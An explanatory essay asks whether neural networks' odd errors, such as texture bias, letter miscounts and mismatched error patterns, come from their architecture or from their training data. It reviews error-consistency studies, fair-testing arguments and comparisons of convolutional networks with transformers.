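# Do machine errors come from alien architecture or from a different training diet?

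## What are the two explanations, and which errors do they cover?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a skill from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They now match or beat people on many tests of recognising pictures and handling language, but they make some mistakes that people hardly ever make. Researchers offer two main explanations. One is that networks compute in a way deeply unlike a brain's, and this alien design causes the odd mistakes. The other is that networks learn from very different material, with different goals, and that a person who grew up on the same material might make the same mistakes. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct, since better material will not repair a faulty design.

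### Three errors

The best-known case comes from image recognition. When experimenters fill the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call the result a cat, while image networks often label it an elephant. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that this difference matters because reliance on shape is perhaps the most basic finding about how people recognise objects.

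An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small to see, yet the network may switch to a wrong label. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) points out that the network may give this wrong label with high confidence.

The third error is miscounting letters. Language models became notorious in 2024 for getting the number of r's in "strawberry" wrong, and Yank-Jacobs (2026) reports in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. Recent models do much better, though how much better depends on the model and its settings. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six models from OpenAI, Google and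 Anthropic five letter-counting questions, each a hundred times per setting. The models answered 80.3% correctly with reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering) switched off, and 99.3% with it on high. Anthropic's two models made no mistakes in either setting. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always miscounted the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy" without reasoning and always counted them correctly with it.

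Lapses still occur in products. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry", but TechRadar (2026) reported that users quickly got it to fail on "cranberry". That September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) described a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode spelled "seventeen" correctly but said it had three e's. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode was running on an older model.

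Letter counting may soon stop being a good example, but models still make other odd errors. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions of a drawing. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 10.6%.

The explanations need to account for which items networks get wrong, since networks aren't simply worse than people. In 2017, the last year of a contest in sorting photographs into a thousand categories, 29 of the 38 teams got more than 95% right, which Bowers and colleagues describe as equal to or better than human performance.

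### How a network learns

A network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. A photograph enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results on. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible answer. Before training, the weights are random, so the answers are useless.

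Training goes in small steps. The program feeds in an example, say a photograph with the label "cat", and reads off *p*, the probability that the network gave to "cat". From this it computes a penalty, the loss, commonly

L = −log *p*

which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Calculus then yields, for every weight *w*, the slope ∂L/∂*w*: how much the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The program moves each weight a short way downhill,

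*w* ← *w* − η · ∂L/∂*w*

where η sets the length of the step, and goes on to the next examples. The procedure is gradient descent. Nothing in the formula mentions whiskers, outlines or fur. Any pattern in the pixels that raises *p* on the training photographs will do.

Language models learn by the same procedure from text. They receive the text as tokens, single units that are often several letters long. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4 receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". The "label" at each point is the next token. Even small models need a lot of text. Rabe and colleagues trained theirs, the largest with several hundred million weights, on about twenty tokens per weight.

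A network's *architecture* is the design its builders fix before training, including its kinds of layers, its connections and how it represents position. A *convolutional network* applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that responds to a patch of fur responds to it wherever it appears. A *transformer*, the design behind today's language models and many image models, has little spatial structure built in and learns which parts of its input to relate to each other.

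The *training diet* is everything outside the system that shapes its learning. It includes the data, their order, and the *input modality*, which is the channel and format of the input (still images, video, sound, text tokens). It also includes the *objective*, the quantity that training pushes the system to improve, such as correct labels or correctly predicted next tokens. Gradient descent, the rule for adjusting the weights, is neither part of the fixed design nor material from outside, and writers differ on whether to count it as architecture or diet.

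Much of the dispute is about *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. If every elephant in the training photographs has both an elephant's shape and an elephant's skin, a learner that goes by shape and a learner that goes by skin will fit the photographs equally well. More photographs of the same kind won't distinguish them. Inductive bias leads a learner to one solution or the other. The cat in elephant skin tests which one, because its shape and skin belong to different animals.

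### The case for architecture

On the whole, networks' mistakes do not look like human mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) compared the mistakes of human annotators with those of several image classifiers. The classifiers' mistakes resembled one another's and differed from the people's. If networks were just learning imperfectly about the same world that people know, their mistakes ought to look something like human ones.

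In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), people under time pressure had about the same error rate as image networks but went wrong on different pictures. The time pressure matters because people in such studies usually have time to look twice, whereas signals in a standard image network pass through once, from input to output, so the extra time might otherwise explain the difference in errors. Networks failed where they missed an object's overall structure and followed misleading details or textures. Hurried people showed nearly the opposite pattern, tending to fail where the overall structure was ambiguous and only details or texture could have settled the matter. This contrast comes from looking through the problem images, though, and a firm test would need objects whose texture and structure vary independently.

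The most telling experiment for the architecture explanation is one that Bowers and colleagues report from their own group. The experimenters added single pixels to photographs so that the pixel's position indicated the category. The networks could have sorted the images by what they showed, but they learned to use the pixel, even when a person could barely see it. Since both cues were available, the preference for the pixel came from something in the learner. The strongest version of the architecture explanation generalises from this result. It holds that data never fully determine what a learner takes from them, that the remainder comes from how the learner computes, and that people and networks differ in that remainder. On this view, more data of the usual kind will remove particular errors but not their source.

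No single design feature seems to cause texture errors. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) note in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* that networks prefer texture whatever their architecture, dataset or training objective, so the small filters of convolutional networks don't seem to be the explanation. A defender of the architecture explanation can argue that the cause is something deeper that all such networks share. A sceptic can reply that nearly all of them also learned from sharp still photographs, so the shared cause could be their training diet.

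### The case for diet

On the network's side of the formula above, calling the cat an elephant is hardly a mistake. Shape and texture go together in nature and in the standard photograph collections, so texture is good evidence of category, and a network that relies on it has solved the problem its trainers set. The answer becomes an error only when an experimenter separates the two cues and scores the result by human habits.

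Those habits come from a very different upbringing. A baby sees poorly at first, with little sharpness, contrast or colour. Its world moves, and it can reach out and turn things over. Nobody scores it on picking one of a thousand labels for each thing it sees. A fair test of the strongest form of the diet explanation would therefore compare the machine with a human raised on the machine's diet.

Suppose someone has spent their whole life in a room where still photographs flash up one at a time, each followed by a single word, and they must guess the word to be fed. They have no objects to handle and never see anything move, so they have never watched a cat walk out from behind a chair and have had little reason to learn where one thing stops and the next begins. If they were shown the cat in elephant skin after a million photographs, it is far from obvious that they would answer "cat".

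A person could be raised only on text in which one sign stands for "str", another for "aw" and another for "berry". Having never seen the alphabet itself, they would have to work out how many r's are in "strawberry" from whatever remarks about spelling the text happened to contain. If they answered two, most of us would attribute the mistake to the script before considering a fault in their brain.

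No one can run either experiment on a person, so how convincing they are depends on the reader's guess about the outcome. That guess is less safe for the photographs than for the text. The person in the room has a visual system shaped by evolution, and might well pick out a cat's outline with no help from experience. Bowers and colleagues mention such built-in habits, including rules for grouping parts into wholes, and doubt that training on labels alone would produce them. The signs in the text don't contain the relevant information, and no inborn talent for reading would supply it.

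A very weak version of the experiment has happened by accident. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) attributes about 4 (5%) of the human mistakes it examined on the contest's photograph-sorting task to too few examples. The labeller had 13 sample pictures of each category, and those for the Kelpie, a breed of sheepdog, did not make it clear that the dog can have a brown coat. So people also make mistakes because they have too little data. But this labeller had a lifetime of ordinary seeing, and any beginner at dog breeds might make the same mistake, so it doesn't show how a whole childhood of photographs would affect a person's errors.

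### Where writers actually put the blame

Few authors rely on only one of the explanations. In *The space of minds* (November 2025), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy lists several ways in which language models differ from animals. Models run on transformers rather than brain tissue, and they learn by gradient descent rather than by whatever algorithm brains use. Animals keep learning in a body, while a model starts each time from the same fixed weights. He considers the objective the most important difference because it governs where a learner ends up in the long run. Evolution shaped animals to survive, whereas training shapes language models to imitate human text, solve practice problems and win users' approval. He applies this to the "strawberry" error as well. Animals have to be generally competent, but for a model "failing to do a task does not mean death." He thus ranks diet above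 architecture but includes both. The essay is short and offers no experiment to support the ranking.

Rabe and colleagues instead attribute the same miscount to the tokens, which hide the letters. Yank-Jacobs doubts this because "strawberry" is so common a word that its tokens must be thoroughly familiar. Rabe and colleagues propose adding a description of each token's letters to the layer where tokens enter the network. This is an architectural change, as they call it, but it restores information that the input format had removed, so the categories overlap here.

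Bowers and colleagues seem at first to belong in the architecture camp. They dispute the claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision, objecting that two systems can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, as digital and mechanical clocks do. In support, they cite simulations in which networks learned to classify images by patches of pixels planted in them. When the patches were in suitable positions, these networks matched recordings from a macaque's visual cortex as well as networks with ordinary training did. They also report that the errors of people and a range of networks overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

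Yet the same article reports that the overlap grew in networks with far larger training sets, one of them with 400 million images, though a substantial gap remained. When a network fails to use shape as people do, the article suggests changing its training environment or its architecture. It disputes the claim that present networks see as people do, but leaves open whether training or architecture causes the difference.

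*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) blames errors partly on the training diet and partly on how networks learn from it. Lu and colleagues come closest to blaming diet alone, pointing to "fundamental differences in visual upbringing". Their main evidence is that networks of every architecture they tried relied more on shape when trained on images that started out as poor as a newborn's sight and slowly improved. A third view is that the question is badly posed, because no one can separate the effect of a network's architecture from that of its training data.

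Some of the mixing happens because researchers mostly compare finished systems, which differ in many respects at once. *FlowBench* (2026), for example, tests spatial judgement, including how a scene looks after something in it has moved. People correctly answered 71.3% of the questions about which things are near each other, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 85.6%, though the two answered different subsets of the questions. People went wrong mainly by failing to update the scene, and on questions about depth, every wrong answer they gave had been right before the movement. *FlowBench* does not establish whether the models' advantage came from scale, data or something else.

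## When does an error reveal a real difference in ability?

An odd mistake sometimes reflects the test, although both explanations assume it reflects something about the system that made it. A student who knows the material can fail an exam out of nerves, and a network can give a wrong answer because of the way someone asked the question. In such cases there is no difference in ability for architecture or diet to explain.

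### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in 1965. Following him, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines competence as a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance as the use of that knowledge in concrete situations. Native English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or lose track of sentences that nest one clause inside another. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) attributes these errors to limits such as memory and attention, since the speakers know the grammar. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, cannot follow Mandarin because they lack knowledge of the language.

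Psychologists who study infants and animals often distinguish what their subjects know from what their behaviour shows. Babies who watch puppet shows stare longer at objects that float in the air than at objects that rest on a surface, yet they drop their favourite toys as if they didn't expect them to fall. On Firestone's reading, the babies already know that unsupported objects fall, and poor control of their hands may hide that knowledge.

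Careful testing can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under fair testing conditions. This definition avoids the dispute over whether machines know anything. Judgments of competence then depend heavily on which testing conditions count as fair.

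### What makes a test fair

Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it allows for the different constraints on each side, and proposes three ways to get there.

Experimenters can give a machine human limits. People see sharply only at the centre of their gaze, whereas a network may receive every part of a picture equally sharp. Networks trained on clean photographs do far worse than people on noisy ones. Firestone cites work in which networks with a humanlike fovea, the part of the eye that sees sharply, coped better with distorted images. Some of the gap therefore came from the form in which the networks received pictures, which is part of their diet.

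Experimenters can also put the machine's limits on people. An image network usually has to pick from a fixed list of labels, with no option for "looks a bit like a crossword puzzle but isn't one". When people had to choose from such a list for images that look like meaningless noise, they agreed with the network more often than chance. A single answer can exaggerate a disagreement even between people. Of two visitors looking at Michelangelo's *David*, one might say "man" and the other "marble", though each would have offered the other's word next. But giving people a machine-like constraint doesn't always make their errors match the machine's. The people who had only a brief look at objects in unusual poses still failed on different pictures from the networks.

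A fair comparison sometimes requires giving people and networks different materials. In one experiment, both tried to recognise objects from small patches of photographs. People could name an aeroplane from a patch showing its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch got any smaller, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The experimenters concluded that human vision depends on discrete features and network vision does not, but they had selected the patches using human results. When another group selected patches using the networks' results, the networks showed the same sharp drop. People and networks still needed different patches, which Firestone accepts as a real difference, but a smaller one than a difference in the kind of process.

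Firestone also treats retraining as a way of aligning the task, citing networks that learned to classify by shape after training on images whose texture didn't indicate the category. This stretches the idea of competence. New patches leave a network unchanged, but retraining changes its weights, so the experiment shows what the design can learn, not what the original network could already do. The diet explanation is mostly a claim about what a design can learn, so a defender of it can accept that the original network has no hidden ability to classify by shape and still blame its training.

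### Flattering the human side

Comparisons can also be unfair because they overrate people. The philosopher Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" to mean defining an ability by its human form and then exaggerating how well humans do it. Comparative psychologists made this mistake with apes, for example by testing children on a familiar caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers.

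Buckner applies the point to the complaint that networks need far too much data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, had played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee could not have played more than 50,000. But people may undercount their own examples. They usually count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example, yet human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, or 6,000 to 7,200 in ten minutes. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, sometimes in new combinations. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count.

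That figure is uncertain. Buckner concedes that it is hard to decide which features of human learning to count, and successive glimpses of one toy are much more alike than photographs of thousands of different toys. Still, it suggests that the human training diet is larger than most people assume and very different in kind, because it consists of a great many views of rather few things.

Critics also object that nobody can see why a network gave its answer. Buckner replies that people's accounts of their own reasons are unreliable. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers distract people who have just made a choice, hand them an option they did not pick and ask why they chose it. Most people readily give reasons. This weakens one argument that networks are alien, but it isn't evidence that they work as people do, and Buckner doesn't claim it is.

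Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of bias against language models. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is forgetting that something other than a missing ability may have caused a failure. For example, an experimenter can test whether a model tracks English grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or by checking which one it assigns a higher probability. The two methods give different results, and the probabilities are often the better measure because answering the question also requires the model to talk about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model, one trained only to continue text, may be unable to answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, yet show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different endings.

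Too little computation can have the same effect. Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about somebody who needed larger jars to hold some glow sticks. After a few rounds of processing the model favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". GPT-5.4's miscount of the w's in "waspbewwy" fits this pattern, because it disappeared when reasoning was on.

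The other bias they describe is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks the real ability if it succeeds by a different method from people. A model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if people use a different method. One might object that people are the proper yardstick, because human thought is the only undisputed case of thinking with language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from the human case, but deny that a model must resemble people to have an ability.

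Someone defending a model can blame every failure on auxiliary factors rather than a lack of ability. Looking inside the model partly addresses this problem. Researchers who looked inside small transformers trained on a form of addition found a general method already in place while leftover memorised answers were still spoiling the results. For most failures of large models, nobody has comparable evidence, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

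### Failures that survive fair testing

Firestone's example of a deep difference is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks trained on simple drawings easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but all nine stayed at or near chance on "same or different". The usual explanations for an unfair comparison don't apply, since people and networks chose between the same two answers, sharper eyesight did not explain the human advantage, and even ducklings can do similar tasks. On one such problem people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone compares these networks to Nim, the chimpanzee who was taught signs but did not learn grammar. The finding concerns standard one-pass convolutional networks, and Firestone notes that other networks got past the problem by inefficient brute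 force. It is therefore evidence against one family of designs, not against networks in general.

Language models offer a more disputed case. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes tests with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" GPT-3 had done about as well as people or better on the original puzzles. Mitchell and a colleague then shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and its successors did much worse. Millière and Rathkopf report that defenders of the models replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models could not do reliably without a tool. Whether counting positions is part of drawing the analogy or a separate skill is partly a matter of definition.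 Buckner warns that people who define a competence differently can mistake a difference in their interests for a disagreement about facts.

Control experiments can also reveal a difference behind correct answers. Mitchell's group gave people and AI models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In their other correct answers, the models gave a wrong rule, or one that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea.

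### At which level are networks supposed to be alien?

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The *computational* level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The *algorithmic* level concerns the procedure and internal representations it uses, and the *implementation* level concerns the physical machinery. For example, Quicksort and Mergesort are different procedures for putting a list in order, and either could be carried out by a laptop or by a person sorting index cards.

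The machinery of neural networks is obviously alien, but that explains little, because a laptop and a person with cards can follow the same steps. Millière and Rathkopf leave machinery out of their definition of competence, since requiring a biological brain would exclude networks by definition.

A network may also be alien in the problem it solves. Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the level of the problem being solved. They report that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list far better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A system that learned to predict text is, in a sense, still predicting text while it counts. This kind of difference supports the training diet explanation.

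Most people who call networks alien probably mean their procedures. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) argues that language models often match or surpass people but process and represent language in strikingly different ways. As Ku and colleagues point out, a language model acquires its procedures in training, so an alien procedure need not come from an alien design. Design affects which procedures are easy to learn, and training diet affects which ones are useful. Mitchell counts babies among the "alien intelligences", though a baby's brain has the same basic plan as an adult's.

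### Measuring whether two observers make the same mistakes

Researchers usually can't observe a procedure directly, so they infer it from errors. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a person and a network that each get 80 of 100 pictures right may have missed the same 20 or two entirely different sets of 20. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore proposed *error consistency*, which measures how far two observers succeed and fail on the same items beyond what would be expected from their accuracies alone.

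Suppose the observers are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

c_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The measure compares this with c_obs, the share on which they actually agree in this sense:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Cohen's kappa is a standard statistic for agreement between raters. It is 0 when two observers agree only as often as chance predicts, 1 when they succeed and fail on exactly the same items, and below 0 when they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

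If a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures, their chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 74%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. On 100 pictures, that means both are right on 67 and both wrong on 7, where chance predicts 64 and 4. Most of the 74% agreement comes from both being fairly accurate. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa, when accuracies are equal, as the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap. Here it is as if the network copied the person on about 19% of the pictures and responded independently on the rest.

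A network should not have to reach a kappa of 1, because people don't reach it with each other. Their attention lapses at different moments, and they have different experience of the things in the pictures. If two people typically reach a kappa of 0.4, a network that reaches 0.4 with each of them is as close to a person as another person is. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) therefore took the average kappa between pairs of human observers as the ceiling for recognising silhouettes. On that task, 34 of their 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four matched the ceiling.

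Kappa doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gave, so a person who calls a cat a fox and a network that calls it a teapot count as agreeing. High consistency also doesn't prove a shared procedure, since Quicksort and Mergesort work differently but always give the same output. Geirhos and colleagues hold that zero consistency does show different strategies, but this inference is safe only if the test was fair. A person who sees a picture less sharply than the network receives it may miss different items for that reason alone.

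Kappa is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the margin of uncertainty still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items, and a kappa of 0.19 from 100 pictures would be hard to tell from zero. Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. If a person is right on 80% of items and a network on 95%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person missed every item that the network missed. Klein and colleagues advise choosing items that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the network's accuracy.

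## Do models' errors follow their architecture or their training?

Error consistency can be measured between any two observers, so researchers can compare networks with each other as well as with people. Networks of different designs trained on the same photographs should fail on different pictures if their mistakes come mainly from design, and on the same pictures if their mistakes come mainly from training data.

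### Different designs, similar mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 2020, tried it on sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs used in the photograph-sorting contest. They drew on an experiment in which ten people saw altered pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into sixteen everyday categories, such as chair, dog and car. Some pictures were line drawings, some were black silhouettes, and some combined one object's shape with another's texture, like the cat in elephant skin.

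The networks agreed with one another more than the people agreed with one another on all three kinds of picture. The highest kappa between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently. Networks from the same design family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement across families was also high. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the shape–texture conflicts.

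The study also included CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain. It is recurrent, meaning that signals loop back through its layers instead of passing through once, and it scored highest on a benchmark of how well networks predict the activity of neurons in primates. On the conflict pictures, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.331. Kappa with people was 0.066 for CORnet-S, 0.068 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 0.080 for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Kappa between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Recurrence, which researchers often say image networks lack, left the pattern of mistakes almost unchanged in this case.

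These networks were all convolutional and all had the same training diet, so their agreement could come from either. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of models in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people in a laboratory, on 17 sets of images that included sketches, silhouettes, and blurred and noisy pictures. A patterned mask followed each image to limit any second pass of processing in the viewer's brain. The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks, five vision transformers and eight self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels. Others had learned from far larger collections of up to 940 million images.

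On the sketches, most models, including transformers and self-supervised networks, fell into one large cluster that made the same mistakes. People agreed well with each other but poorly with the cluster. A few models trained on very large datasets fell in between, and some of them agreed more with people than with standard networks.

### One design, two diets

The same study directly tests data against architecture. It compares the errors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with those of other architectures trained on ImageNet, and with those of a second ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Stylized-ImageNet replaces the texture of each photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helps identify the category. The numbers are kappas with the original ResNet-50.

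| Compared network | Sketches | Painted styles | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Shape–texture conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (another convolutional design), ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ViT-S (a transformer), ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 (limited to small patches), ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

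On all five sets, changing the training diet altered the errors more than swapping one convolutional design for another did. It even altered them more than switching to a transformer did, although the difference on silhouettes was negligible.

Geirhos and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because training data contains shortcuts, patterns that predict the right label in that data but aren't what a person would go by. If they are right, any network flexible enough to find the shortcuts will find the same ones, so different designs will make the same mistakes. More flexibility won't help, since a transformer can use a shortcut as easily as a convolutional network can.

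The hypothesis predicts that a network too limited to use the usual shortcuts will make different errors. BagNet-9, which can use only small patches of an image, mostly does. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.14 on silhouettes and 0.31 on sketches, lower than for the ResNet-50 trained on a different diet. So architecture can matter more than diet when it prevents a network from using the shortcuts other networks use. On the conflict pictures, though, BagNet-9 agreed with ResNet-50 almost as much as the transformer did, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis may be wrong.

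I would be careful about concluding from the table that data matter more than architecture in general. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 have fairly similar architectures, while Stylized-ImageNet is a drastic change in training data, made to remove one particular clue. We have no common unit for measuring changes in architecture and changes in data, so the comparison holds only for these particular swaps.

### Do the effects add up?

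Geirhos and colleagues also describe the effects of architecture and data as additive, meaning that each contributes its own share. They base this on accuracy with distorted images, where transformers trained on about a million images did better than standard convolutional networks, and transformers trained on 14 million did better still.

The paper's own regression, which estimates each factor's effect with the others held fixed, complicates this. For accuracy, the benefit of more data depended on the architecture, and transformers had no significant advantage of their own. For error consistency with people, transformers and large datasets each had a separate effect, and the evidence was much stronger for datasets (p = 0.00003) than for transformers (p = 0.02). So "additive" describes the human-likeness of errors better than accuracy. The regression explained about half of the variation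 in error consistency.

The scores of individual models are another reason for caution. ViT-B and ViT-L each came in two versions, and the one trained on more images agreed slightly less with people (0.209 against 0.223 for ViT-B, and 0.206 against 0.222 for ViT-L). A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images scored 0.211, against 0.208 for the standard one. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was the most accurate model on the distorted images but scored only 0.169.

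Small differences between models may also mean very little. The 52 models include two ResNet-50s with ordinary ImageNet training, which scored 0.208 and 0.178. Apparently the details of a training recipe can shift the score by 0.03, about the same as the gap between many of the designs. The lower-scoring ResNet-50 was the baseline for a series of adversarially trained networks, and the score rose from 0.178 to 0.240 as the adversarial training became stronger. The architecture and the original photographs stayed the same throughout the series, so this is fairly clean evidence that training alone can make errors more human-like by this measure.

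The model closest to people was CLIP, at 0.281. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million images with their captions, and the tested version uses a transformer. Its data, objective and architecture all differ from the standard network's, so Geirhos and colleagues tested which difference mattered. They had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which brought no strong improvement. A ResNet-50 trained the way CLIP was did poorly on most distorted images. They concluded that the objective and the architecture work in combination, so neither training nor architecture alone explains CLIP's result.

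Training on large datasets narrowed the gap between models' errors and people's more on some test sets than on others. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and shape–texture conflicts, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. On the other twelve sets, where models were more accurate than people, the gap stayed large. Unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go, so the difference in accuracy may explain part of that gap.

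### Augmentations or the objective?

If diet matters, the next thing to know is which part of it. Two lines of research seem to disagree.

Most of the self-supervised networks in the 2021 study handled distorted images no better than ordinary networks. The exception was SimCLR, which did well on noisy images, low-contrast images and images that keep only fine detail. SimCLR has a contrastive objective, which trains the network to match two altered copies of the same photograph and to tell them apart from copies of other photographs. These alterations, called augmentations, include random cropping, colour distortion and blur. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary labels with the same augmentations did just as well, so SimCLR's advantage came from the augmentations rather than the objective.

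Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, found that a network's agreement with people depends more on its training objective than on its architecture. They used 1.46 million human answers to a task in which people see pictures of three different things and choose the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone would pick the candelabra. A network can take the same test without any further training. It turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and the two pictures with the most similar lists count as the pair, which leaves the third as the odd one out. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and people disagree often enough that no method could match more than about 67%.

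The study's most useful evidence comes from its controlled comparisons. ResNet-50 models trained with different objectives varied substantially in how well they matched people. Changing the architecture while keeping the objective fixed hardly affected the match, even though the networks differed a good deal in how well they classified photographs. The number of weights made no difference. Models trained on images paired with text, or on larger and more varied collections, generally matched people better. But models trained on EcoSet, a collection designed to match human perception better, matched people less well than models trained on ImageNet.

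Muttenthaler and colleagues then fitted a simple linear adjustment to each network's representations, using some of the human answers, and tested it on pictures it had not covered. The match improved, and the differences between objectives shrank. That suggests to me that part of the objective's effect is on how a network arranges its information, and that networks trained with several different objectives contain much of the information people use. Models trained on 400 million images with text did about as well as models trained on 6.6 billion, at 60 to 61.5%, so more of the same data probably won't close the remaining gap.

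Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, also singled out the objective, but they compared models with each other, not with people. They measured how similar the representations of 64 vision models were on 23 datasets and checked whether the pattern carried over from one dataset to another, such as whether two models that represent raccoons in similar ways also represent sunflowers in similar ways. Patterns of similarity carried over best among self-supervised models and worst among models trained on labels, while architecture mattered little. The objective partly overlapped with the data, however. For instance, only the image–text models had learned from the very largest collections, and every model trained on one mid-sized version of ImageNet had learned from labels.

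These studies therefore measured different things, and their results can all be true:

- Geirhos and colleagues tested augmentations against the objective on accuracy with distorted images.
- Muttenthaler and colleagues measured whether a network's internal similarities match human judgments of similarity.
- Ciernik and colleagues measured whether similarities between networks are stable from one dataset to another.

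None of the three results shows whether networks and people make the same errors. A network could group cats with dogs, as people do, and still misclassify different photographs of cats. The two candidates also overlap in contrastive training, because the augmentations determine which images the objective treats as the same. Across the studies, though, the choice between convolutional networks and transformers had little to do with the effects.

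### Where architecture leaves a mark

Architecture matters more in comparisons with people, though which architecture comes closer to them depends on the measure. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with a ResNet. All were trained on the same two versions of ImageNet, but on different schedules. On images whose shape and texture conflicted, the transformers had higher error consistency with people than the ResNet did. The categories they tended to miss were also closer to those people miss.

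Tuli and colleagues then looked at what each category was mistaken for. With sixteen categories there are 16 × 15 = 240 possible kinds of mistake, such as calling a car a truck or a dog. By this measure the ResNet was closer to people. So a transformer may match people better than a ResNet does in which pictures it gets wrong, while giving wrong answers that are less like theirs.

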